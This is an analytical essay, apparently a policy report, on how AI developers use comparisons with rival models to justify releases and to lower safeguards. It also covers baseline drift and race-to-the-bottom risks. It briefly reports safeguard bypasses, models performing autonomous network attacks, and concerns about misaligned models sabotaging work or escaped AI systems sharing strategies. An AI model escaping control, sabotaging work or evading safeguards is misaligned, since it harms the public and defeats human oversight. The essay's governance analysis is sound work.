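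Anthropic now wants a version of this comparison to become standard. It is drafting a scale for the severity of safeguard bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The four proposed criteria are how many kinds of attack a bypass helps with, how easily people can use it, how easily they can find it, and "capability gain". A bypass scores low on capability gain if widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same thing. This is a sensible way to decide which bypass to fix first, but the same bypass could score lower a year later if open models improve.

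The dispute also illustrates how much easier it is to correct a hosted model than an open-weight one. Anthropic fixed the bypass within 18 days, even though it thought the bypass was minor. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, neither the company nor the government could have done anything comparable.

### When equal scores don't mean equal help

Developers who compare benchmark scores assume that two models with similar scores would be about equally useful to an attacker, but the new model could be more or less useful than the open one.

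Open models differ most obviously in the hardware they need. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, so a user needs at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters, to fit on one such processor. Two of the models it used for comparison were DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, which has about a trillion. A small model that only matches a large one on a biology test can still add risk, because more people can run it privately and retrain it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only test scores, not how easily people can run or retrain each model. That omission may be the most serious gap in the gpt-oss argument.

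Attackers can avoid the hardware problem by paying someone else to run the model. Provos reports that Z.ai charges $1.40 per million input tokens (pieces of words) for GLM-5.2, compared with $10 for Fable 5. But a hosting company can monitor and block customers, so attackers afraid of getting caught may still want their own machines.

The comparison also depends on the user's skill and tools. Provos reproduced Mythos-style findings with older Claude models and the open-weight GLM-5.1, using software he had written to guide the models through the work. He concludes that blocking one model achieves little because the same process runs on another. His results are good evidence of what an expert can do with good tools, but weaker evidence about novices, who may depend on the model to plan the work and detect its own mistakes.

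Models with similar scores can also differ in how often their answers mislead users. On a test of factual questions about people, OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers 49% of the time, compared with 36% for its closed model o4-mini. As a harmless test, Provos asked GLM-5.1 to design a yeast that produces caffeine. The answer mixed established methods with invented parts without distinguishing them, and its target yield was more than 100,000 times higher than any published. An expert would notice these problems quickly, but a beginner might spend weeks on the design.

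Refusals can make a weaker open model more useful to an attacker than a stronger closed one. The Next Web reports that in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark. Another nonprofit, FAR.AI, did find hundreds of ways to broadly bypass the safeguards of two other closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an open-weight developer still can't assume that attackers can already use all of a closed model's capabilities.

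OpenAI's comparison had a mild form of this problem. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse, as an upper estimate of how much help attackers could get by evading the public model's safeguards. This is a good way to test whether gpt-oss was more capable than o3, but it probably overstates how much help people could already get from o3.

### How far behind open models are

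General benchmarks make the gap between open and closed models look small. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task (Özcan et al.). By July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 consistently ranked among the top three models on the benchmarks the company published (Fortune, 2026). In October, by Moonshot's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% (Constantin).

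Tests of dangerous skills show a larger gap. The British government's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 was also significantly worse at writing exploits. But it was well ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the open model with the strongest cyber skills, which reached step 11, according to TechInformed. In earlier tests, four closed models available to the public had completed the whole attack, the best of them in seven of ten attempts.

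Kimi K3's strong general scores were therefore a poor guide to its hacking ability. The Decoder suggests a possible reason. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, which would have included little about hacking because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. Whether or not the accusation is true, the results are a good reason to compare models on the specific harm in question.

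A model that is less capable than the leading models can still be dangerous. The two agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks.

### Advice on choosing the comparison

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* advises open-weight developers to compare each new model with existing tools and with closed models, and to scale their precautions to the result. The framework's authors are Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, and Z.ai, which has a commercial interest in releasing open models. They say a model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive testing and outside audits. One that matches them needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance, and one well below them needs only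 light measures, such as simplified evaluations.

This scale makes sense for deciding where to spend a limited testing budget, but it is a poor guide to danger. Kimi K3 was much worse than the best closed models at attacking networks, but it could still attack a small company. As closed models improve, increasingly dangerous open models will qualify for light measures. The scale also counts closed models' abilities in open developers' favor, even where safeguards keep attackers from using those abilities.

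Other parts of the framework limit the damage. It sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes, and developers should suspend the release of any model that crosses one. They should also test what a well-resourced attacker could turn the model into. After any material change to the training, tools or release method, they should repeat the affected tests instead of relying on an earlier comparison.

The framework also advises developers to consider options besides publishing the weights or keeping them secret. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in stages. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staged release is probably the framework's most useful advice, because it gives the developer time to discover that its comparison was wrong while it can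 still withdraw the model.

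## Lowering safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones

A developer can compare its model's capabilities with a rival's to argue that its own model adds too little to be dangerous. A developer that admits its model is dangerous can still argue that strong safeguards would achieve little, because attackers could get the same help from a rival with weaker ones. This second argument applies counterfactual availability to safeguards. It is harder to accept than the first because the developer concedes that its model could help someone do great harm.

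### From rating a model to protecting it

Williams and colleagues analysed this practice for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of them referred to competitors' models, explicitly or by implication. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so mainly to judge how much a model adds to existing tools. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind went further and reserved the option to weaken their own protections.

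OpenAI's first policy (2023) and DeepMind's (2024) had no provisions for lowering safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones, and Anthropic's first policy (2023) had only an exception for emergencies. By April 2025, all three companies had broader provisions. The timing makes sense because a company has few burdensome safeguards to lower while it can still argue that its models are too limited to cause severe harm. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that its models' own limitations had so far made them safe to deploy, but that it was close to building systems that could create a real risk of severe harm.

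### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

The April 2025 framework has a short section titled "Marginal risk". It covers the case in which another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability, the two levels at which OpenAI requires safeguards, without protecting it comparably. OpenAI could then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

1. It rigorously confirms that this has happened.
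2. It judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions constrain OpenAI to some extent. It has to consider the overall risk, so it can't lower its safeguards merely because a rival's are weaker. It also has to announce any such change, which would at least give outsiders a chance to object.

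However, the conditions set no fixed minimum. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase in the risk of it. OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the rival, but if the rival's model has no safeguards, a single filter that attackers can easily evade would satisfy that promise.

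The clause also covers Critical models, for which the framework otherwise requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Read literally, the clause could let OpenAI relax that requirement because a rival had ignored the danger. The condition about overall risk should prevent this in most cases, but OpenAI would judge its own compliance. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, the board can reverse the decision, and the clause requires no one else's approval.

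Another passage in the framework may matter more in practice. When the Safety Advisory Group reviews whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of how well other companies protect their models. The four conditions don't clearly apply to this ordinary review, so the group could accept weaker safeguards because rivals had already raised the baseline risk, without rigorous confirmation or a public announcement. It could also treat a higher baseline as a reason for more caution, since the framework doesn't specify how the baseline should affect the decision. OpenAI could close this gap by applying the four conditions to both passages.

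### The clause in 2026

When OpenAI promised in August 2026 to revise the framework, it did not mention the marginal-risk clause, so it is unclear whether the revised version will keep it. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework to its Astra model on September 1. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, describes a framework for the company's new training practices as work in progress. The clause therefore seems to have remained in place until at least that date.

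OpenAI's other policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, has no competitor clause. Under this policy, if a model's risk after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy it until it has added enough protection. OpenAI would still be bound by this rule if it used the competitor clause in the policy that has one. How much this helps depends on what level of risk OpenAI considers acceptable.

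### Google DeepMind's clauses

Google DeepMind's February 2025 version was broader than OpenAI's clause. As Williams and colleagues quote it, the company's adoption of its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". DeepMind removed this line in September 2025 but kept the idea. The September version says some mitigations have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. It also lets DeepMind adjust its recommended security levels if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

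The reasoning works better for security than for most other safeguards, because a thief needs only one copy of a dangerous model. But DeepMind goes too far in writing that its adoption of these mitigations would reduce society's risk effectively "only if all relevant organisations" provide similar protection. Suppose three companies have equivalent models, each with a 20% chance of being stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is about 49%. If one company alone cuts its chance to 2%, the overall chance falls to about 37%, which is a large benefit.

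DeepMind's claim is closer to the truth if the other companies are very careless. If each of them has a 90% chance of losing its weights, the same improvement lowers the chance that at least one company loses its weights only from 99.2% to 99.0%. (Thieves who fail at one company may also try harder at the next, which would reduce the benefit in both cases.) So the value of acting alone depends on how bad the others' security is, and DeepMind would need to estimate that before using the clause.

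The passages that Williams and colleagues reproduce from DeepMind's policy are also looser than OpenAI's clause, because they contain no promise to announce an adjustment or to stay more protective than the rival.

### Anthropic's path from an exception to a general approach

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and only in consultation with governments. The example was a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in a situation where AI itself would help to stop it. The exception was therefore meant for defending against the reckless actor, not for saving money on safeguards that no longer made a difference.

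The October 2024 version, which Williams and colleagues found largely unchanged in May 2025, had a much lower bar. Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

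In that sentence, the company assumes what it ought to prove. OpenAI would have to assess whether the overall risk would rise, whereas Anthropic inferred from the rival's behaviour that its own contribution would be small. The clause could also apply before the rival's model existed, based on a forecast. In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The promise to seek regulation was good because effective regulation would remove the reason for lowering safeguards.

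Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from February 24, replaced this clause with a new structure. The company explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on several developers, so each one's sensible choice depends on what the others do. If one paused to improve safety while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

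The 2024 clause already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had weaker ones. Anthropic therefore overstates how strict its previous policy was when it describes it as a commitment to make its models acceptably safe in absolute terms, whatever other developers did. The larger change is that Anthropic can now fall short of the stricter standard without invoking an exception. Under the old policy, it would have had to lower a safeguard that its own rules required. Under the new one, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of others from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations if other developers don't.

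How much this matters depends on the danger. For help with known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections and expects to keep meeting the industry-wide standard. For AI that could automate research, the two lists differ much more. The industry-wide standard calls for a strong argument that even users backed by leading states would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Meeting that standard would probably require security at roughly the fourth of five levels on RAND's scale.

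Anthropic promises substantial measures of its own: ambitious security research, close monitoring of its internal AI development, alignment tests, and published reports with outside review. But it also writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced", so its promises are weakest for the systems it expects to be most dangerous.

### Rules for arguing from marginal risk

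Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July 8, keeps this approach and sets rules for using comparisons with rivals. It defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

Much depends on how "unavoidably" is interpreted. A rival can't recall an open-weight model it has already released, but its hosted model poses a risk only as long as the rival chooses to run it with weaker safeguards. Anthropic can't make that choice for another company, although a government could. If several developers treat one another's risks as unavoidable, each can conclude that its own model adds little to a danger that they could avoid together.

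Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. It must also make four extra disclosures if it judges that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high and it is relying partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead:

- what it knows about how its capabilities and safeguards, current and future, compare with those of relevant competitors
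- how the comparison affected its risk assessment
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the analysis plays a "major role" in the decision, the board must approve the report, and so must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report and then inform the board and the trust.

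This improves on the 2024 clause because readers would see the comparison as well as its conclusion, and people outside management could refuse to approve it. But Anthropic's management decides, at least at first, whether the industry-wide risk is high and whether the analysis played a major role. If the company rated the risk as moderate, it could rely on marginal risk without making the four disclosures. The policy also requires Anthropic to disclose only what it knows about its competitors, which is a lower standard than OpenAI's promise to rigorously confirm a rival's position.

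### Commitments that a careful rival triggers

Comparison with rivals can also lead a developer to raise its safeguards. Anthropic's policy has an appendix of commitments that depend on how advanced and how careful its competitors are. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
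|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that strong argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
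| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These commitments do not cover the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic would not have a clear lead and could not show that every competitor was safe, so neither commitment to delay would apply. Neither would apply if the situation were uncertain, because both require clear or strong evidence. Since April 2026, the policy has stated that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances, and the current version adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so. This statement of intent is much weaker than the commitments in the table.

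METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after the review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. What Anthropic has promised to do therefore now depends partly on how careful its competitors are.

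### How the Risk Reports use the comparison

Anthropic explains how it applies the policy in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic sets out to assess both the marginal and the "absolute" risk of each danger. Marginal risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is what the industry-wide risk would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

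This definition of absolute risk is unusual. It is a good test of whether Anthropic's conduct would be acceptable as a general rule, and a careless rival can't make the result look better. But it doesn't estimate the total risk people actually face, which could be much higher if other developers are less careful than Anthropic.

Anthropic assessed four dangers and rated each one low or very low, though with substantial uncertainty about novel weapons. Ratings like these would not trigger the four disclosures under the rules in version 3.4, because Anthropic was not arguing that it contributed only a small share of a high industry-wide risk.

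Competition still affected the conclusion through the benefits Anthropic counted. Anthropic judged that continuing development passed a cost-benefit test for society because it kept the company in a position to do useful things. The report's examples include making safety practices practical and informing the world about AI. A reader who doubts that Anthropic's position at the frontier makes the world safer would have to redo the cost-benefit calculation, even if they accepted every risk rating.

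The next report came out on August 14 and covered the period to July 15. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from very low to low. The blogger thezvi approves of the report covering both absolute and marginal risk.

The August report's argument about misalignment mostly doesn't rely on comparisons with other developers. Anthropic bases it on eight claims, none of which is about competitors' models. Two of them are that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. If the claims are sound, the risk would be low even if Anthropic were the only AI developer, which makes this a better kind of argument than one from marginal risk.

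### Whether a company has used such a clause

Formal use of these clauses would be easiest to detect at OpenAI, because the company promised to acknowledge it. The safeguards that OpenAI described in August 2026 were all new or stricter. Anthropic worries that one developer could pause while others move ahead quickly without safeguards, but its July 2026 policy still says this situation "has not yet arisen". Neither company's document indicates that it has lowered safeguards because of a rival.

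The lack of an announcement from DeepMind is weaker evidence, since the clauses quoted from its policy don't require one. Informal use would also be hard to see at any company, because employees who know that a competitor has weaker filters might plan less ambitious safeguards from the start, and the company would never have to lower them.

### The case for taking rivals into account

The argument for these clauses is strongest when a rival's dangerous model is already public, unprotected and easy to use. Extra safeguards on another model then inconvenience legitimate users and cost money, but barely slow attackers down. The company could spend the money on something more helpful, such as better detection of attacks. Williams and colleagues criticise the clauses but accept that it seems reasonable to scale back a safeguard that no longer reduces total risk much.

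Safeguards can add substantial expense and delay. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. In the summer of 2026, the company also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. A company that alone accepted such expenses and delays for years could fall behind its rivals.

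If the careful company does fall behind, it may lose its say in how the most capable models behave, and governments may be less likely to seek its advice. Safety researchers also need access to strong models. If only careless companies have them, less safety research will happen, and nobody will show that a leading model can be both useful and well protected. On this view, a company that pauses alone gives up its influence without much reducing the danger.

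A conditional promise may also be more honest than an absolute one that competitive pressure would force a company to abandon, because the company states in advance when the promise would lapse. Conditions can encourage cooperation too. Anthropic's offer to match careful competitors gives each company a reason to make its safeguards easy for others to check.

This is a serious argument, but it is a much better reason to keep developing models than to weaken their safeguards. Anthropic's example is a company that pauses while others continue. A filter on questions about dangerous pathogens, by contrast, has drawbacks but is unlikely to decide who leads the industry. Williams and colleagues add that strong safeguards can be commercially useful, since they may attract customers and staff, prepare a company for regulation and limit reputational damage after an incident. A company using the argument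 should therefore have to show that the particular safeguard it wants to drop threatens its competitive position.

OpenAI's actions in 2026 are some evidence that companies can bear these costs without waiting for others, since its August announcement did not make the pause or the monitoring conditional on what rivals did. But OpenAI acted after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical threshold, so it had its own reasons to act. It is also too soon to know whether the delay hurt its business.

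Another weakness of the argument about influence is that any company can believe it is the careful one. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overestimate their own safety measures and underestimate their competitors', and that competition makes this worse. For example, three developers could each keep going to stop the other two from winning, because each believes it is the careful one.

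### What a company would have to establish

According to Williams and colleagues, a company claiming that lowering its safeguards would not add meaningful risk has to establish that the competitor's model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, that this model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that weakening the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. As of October 2025, none of the companies' frameworks explained how they would do this.

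Companies have trouble judging the capabilities of even their own models, so judging a rival's is difficult. When Anthropic was unsure about Claude Opus 4, it assumed the worst and added safeguards. Assuming the worst about a rival's model can have the opposite effect, because a company may conclude that dangerous help is already available and lower its own safeguards. A company should therefore require stronger evidence to conclude that a rival's model is dangerous than to conclude that its own is. Companies can get better evidence by testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

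Safeguards are even harder to compare. A company may see a competitor's model answer a dangerous question but not know whether the competitor would detect the user and close the account. Two companies can also get equally good results with different methods. According to Williams and colleagues, companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards, so they probably can't tell whether a competitor's are equivalent.

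Outsiders can see little of a company's safeguards, so competitors can misjudge them. The Next Web reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not cover contractor chats. A competitor relying on Anthropic's published protections would have overestimated them. That mistake would not have led the competitor to lower its own safeguards, but a company could just as easily miss a protection that a rival keeps confidential and lower its own safeguards as a result.

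Even a company with accurate information about its rival has to decide what counts as a meaningful increase in risk, which safeguards it can reduce, and by how much. OpenAI would have to avoid a "meaningful" increase, and Anthropic's 2024 clause assumed a "small" one, but neither company defined its term numerically.

### Would attackers switch?

The total risk of misuse stays the same only if the rival's model is a full substitute for the company's own. Williams and colleagues give three conditions for this, assuming the models are equally capable.

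The first is awareness, meaning that attackers know the other model can help them. They may not know this, because information about a model's dangerous abilities is often not public. An attacker may try the best-known model, so lowering the safeguards on a famous product could help people who would never have found the alternative. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment. This would hold the company to account, but attackers could also learn from the announcement that a dangerous model with weak safeguards exists.

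Switching must also be easy. Williams and colleagues think it usually is, except perhaps from a hosted model to an open-weight one.

The last condition, which they consider unlikely to hold, is that the two models have no complementary strengths, so using both gives attackers no extra help. One model might be better at planning an attack, for example, and the other at solving technical problems. Even two models with the same average score can fail at different things, so an attacker who gets stuck with one can try the other.

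An invented example illustrates how much these conditions matter. Suppose 100 people want to carry out an attack. Each has a 2% chance of success with an unprotected model and a 0.5% chance without one. One company has a model with good safeguards, and a rival has released an equally capable unprotected model.

| What attackers do | Expected successes while the second company keeps its safeguards | Expected successes after it drops them |
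|---|---|---|
| All 100 use the rival's model | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Only 80 use the rival's model | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Only 80 use the rival's model, and access to both models raises success to 2.5% | 1.7 | 2.4 |

In the first row, the company is right that its safeguards achieve nothing. In the second, 20 people don't know about the rival's model or can't use it, and dropping the safeguards raises the expected number of successful attacks by about 18%. In the third, those 20 people get only the second company's model, but the other 80 now have both, and the increase is about 41%. The company could not use a capability test to find out which row it was in, because the two models have the same capabilities in all three.

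The example is unfair to the developers in one respect, because it removes the safeguards completely. OpenAI would have to keep some, and a small reduction might have a small effect. But OpenAI would still need evidence about attackers' behaviour to roughly estimate how many would switch.

### Accidents and loss of control

The argument that people could use a competitor's model instead does not apply to harms that nobody intends. Williams and colleagues give the examples of chatbots that offer bad health advice, assist suicide attempts or worsen users' mental health. Such harms tend to grow with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. If one company drops its protections and a second follows, the second company's users become exposed and the first company's users are no safer. The same may be true of structural risks, which arise from how AI changes the institutions and incentives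 around it.

This objection has limited force against OpenAI's clause as written, because the clause applies only to three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It would not permit weaker protection against bad health advice. The objection matters more if companies start applying the same reasoning to their products in general.

Loss of control is a more serious problem for the clauses, because the companies' policies do cover it. OpenAI's clause extends to AI that improves itself, and Anthropic's collective-action reasoning covers sabotage by misaligned models. An attacker choosing between models may need only one, but an AI system's escape from one company does not make an escape at another any less likely, so small independent risks of this kind roughly add up. Williams and colleagues warn that escaped systems might even exchange code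 and strategies, producing hybrids that are harder to control than either system alone.

A developer can reply that staying at the frontier lets it make other systems safer through its research, its example or its influence on regulation. These benefits might be real and might even outweigh the added danger, but the developer needs evidence of both, and a competitor's weak safeguards don't provide it.

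## How each release shifts the baseline for the next

When developers compare a new model with rivals or with earlier models, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Many small increases in risk can therefore add up to a large one that nobody would have approved in a single step, even if every developer measures carefully and reports honestly. This problem, called baseline drift, is the main objection to comparative safety arguments.

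### Twelve releases that follow the rule

Suppose a regulator allows any model that is no more than 25% riskier than the riskiest model already available. If each new model is 20% riskier than the one before, every release complies. After n releases, the risk is 1.2ⁿ times the starting level, so after twelve it is about 8.9 times as high.

A second regulator compares every model with the starting level and never allows more than twice that risk.

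| Release | Risk (start = 1) | Added by this release | Passes the 25% rule? | Passes the fixed limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.20 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.24 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.29 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 2.07 | 0.35 | Yes | No |
| 8 | 4.30 | 0.72 | Yes | No |
| 12 | 8.92 | 1.49 | Yes | No |

The second regulator rejects the fourth model, so the risk stays at 1.73 if developers obey.

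This might look like a reason to stop measuring differences altogether, but the differences contain all the information the first regulator needed. If R₀ is the starting risk and R₁ to R₁₂ are the levels after each release, then

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R₁₂ − R₁₁) = R₁₂ − R₀

because every term in between cancels. In the example, the twelve increases sum to 7.9. If the first regulator had kept a running total and stopped when it passed 1, it would have rejected the fourth model too. Its mistake was to test each increase alone and then forget it.

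Stating the limit as a percentage made the drift worse, because a 20% increase at the twelfth release adds over seven times as much risk as a 20% increase at the first. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends absolute amounts instead. A limit of 0.25 units per release would have stopped the third model. But an absolute limit on each release only slows the drift, since developers could still add 0.25 units every time, which would bring the risk to 4 units after twelve releases.

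A developer can also get around the 25% rule by releasing more often. A model that is 44% riskier than the last one fails, but two successive releases, each 20% riskier than the one before, both pass and raise the risk by the same 44%.

Drift can also be hard to see in trial results. Suppose each new model raises novices' success at a dangerous task by two percentage points, and the developer tests it against the previous model with 100 people in each group. A trial of that size has less than a 10% chance of detecting the increase. After twelve models, success could rise from 10% to 34% while nearly every trial showed no significant uplift. A trial of the same size comparing the twelfth model with the original baseline would almost certainly detect the difference.

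### Small steps that add up

Support for judging models by marginal risk grew quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review written for governments, recorded a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged this way. In a discussion of open-weight models, where a shifting baseline is hardest to reverse, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warned that increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a substantial total even if each one appears acceptable.

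The AI companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, recognises the problem too. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls it "risk creep", in which several models each add too little risk to cross a threshold but together raise it significantly. This matters because the forum's members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which all use comparisons of some kind in their policies.

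*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* makes the stronger claim that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. Risk grows this way in the example above, where the rule sets a percentage. With an absolute limit, risk could grow exponentially only if the number of releases did too, and the paper notes that developers release more models every year. It calls this choice of baseline a "slippery slope" and rejects it most firmly for open-weight developers who compare a new release with their own previous one.

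The same paper doesn't treat every small increase as unacceptable. In its example, evaluators might detect a 10% gain on a single measure, such as accuracy, without considering it significant. It recommends that they then look for other dangerous abilities. That is sensible, since twelve 10% gains in a row would more than triple a score that started low enough.

The "boiling frog" comparison covers two slightly different processes. Ziosi and colleagues use it for shifting baselines, which may let absolute risk rise undetected across the industry. Williams and colleagues use it for several companies each weakening their safeguards a little because a competitor's are weaker, which can raise risk even if no model becomes more capable. The two processes can happen together, and their effects would multiply. If a model made attacks 20% more likely to succeed and weaker safeguards let 20% more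 attackers use it, expected harm would rise by 44%.

Williams and colleagues expect a gradual increase in risk to cause less immediate public backlash than a sudden one, though journalists and researchers might still notice the trend, especially after an incident. The lack of a backlash is therefore little evidence that the total risk is acceptable.

### One careless release

Standards can also fall suddenly. Williams and colleagues describe a "race to the bottom", in which one company abandons safety norms and others follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage. If every company measures itself against its competitors, the least responsible one sets the standard for the industry.

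The 25% rule shows how this could happen even if only one company breaks the rule. If the riskiest model available has a risk of 1, the next model may have a risk of up to 1.25. If a company then ignores the rule and releases a model with a risk of 5, every company that obeys the rule may release a model with a risk of up to 6.25. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that irresponsible developers can shift the baseline for everyone.

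Removing the careless model might not undo the damage. If its developer withdraws it after a month, but a competitor has already released a model with a risk of 6, the baseline stays at 6. One company's lapse would have permanently raised the baseline, even though the competitor followed the rule.

Preventing this would take a different remedy from preventing gradual drift. A running total would catch the twelve small releases, because each developer's results are enough to calculate it. It would not stop the careless company, which was not following any rule. To contain the effect of that company's release, the other developers would have to leave it out of their baseline, or a government would have to intervene.

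Clauses in company policies that allow weaker safeguards in response to competitors could lead to a race to the bottom. Even OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a careless developer would let it lower its safeguards most of the way to that developer's level.

### More developers, more increases

An online critic of marginal risk points out that the number of developers matters as well as the size of each step. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. Over a year, one company doing this would raise the risk by about 13%, while ten would raise it to 3.3 times its starting level.

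This calculation assumes that each company's increase adds to the others'. That is plausible if the companies keep overtaking one another, or if each runs its own risk of an accident. It is much less plausible if ten companies release equivalent models that help the same attackers, because the second model adds little and the tenth adds almost nothing.

The critic estimates that one developer's marginal risk is only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter offers a counterexample, which is more interesting in full than in its simple version with three equal chances of catastrophe. In the full version, each of three developers has an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, but only a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. The first developer to build such a system determines the outcome, since a safe system would prevent later dangerous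 ones.

| Developers | Chance that someone builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points to a risk that is already 86.4%. The critic accepted the correction. Developers also use similar technology, so their risks are correlated, which can make an extra developer's contribution even smaller. But more developers may also mean fiercer competition, which could lead all of them to take more risks. The table leaves out this effect.

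The increases in the last column still sum to 89.28 points. If all three developers are already at work, each can say that stopping alone would avoid only 2.88 points, even though stopping together would avoid all 89.28. The commenter agreed that the calculation leaves out the possibility of coordination.

The critic also argued that a developer facing a 72% chance of killing everyone would presumably not want to go first. This would resemble what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which everyone prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. A stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer gains by going ahead whatever the others do. At lower risk, going ahead looks profitable, so the problem is more like a prisoner's dilemma, and developers are more tempted to use a small marginal risk as an excuse.

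Another participant objected that nobody justifies building advanced AI this way, because developers think their involvement improves the odds of a good future. The critic replied that the concern was the concept's growing role in institutions, not anyone's motives. Both points are fair, since a developer can have good reasons for taking part, but it should state and defend them rather than argue that its absence would change little.

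### The baseline really has moved

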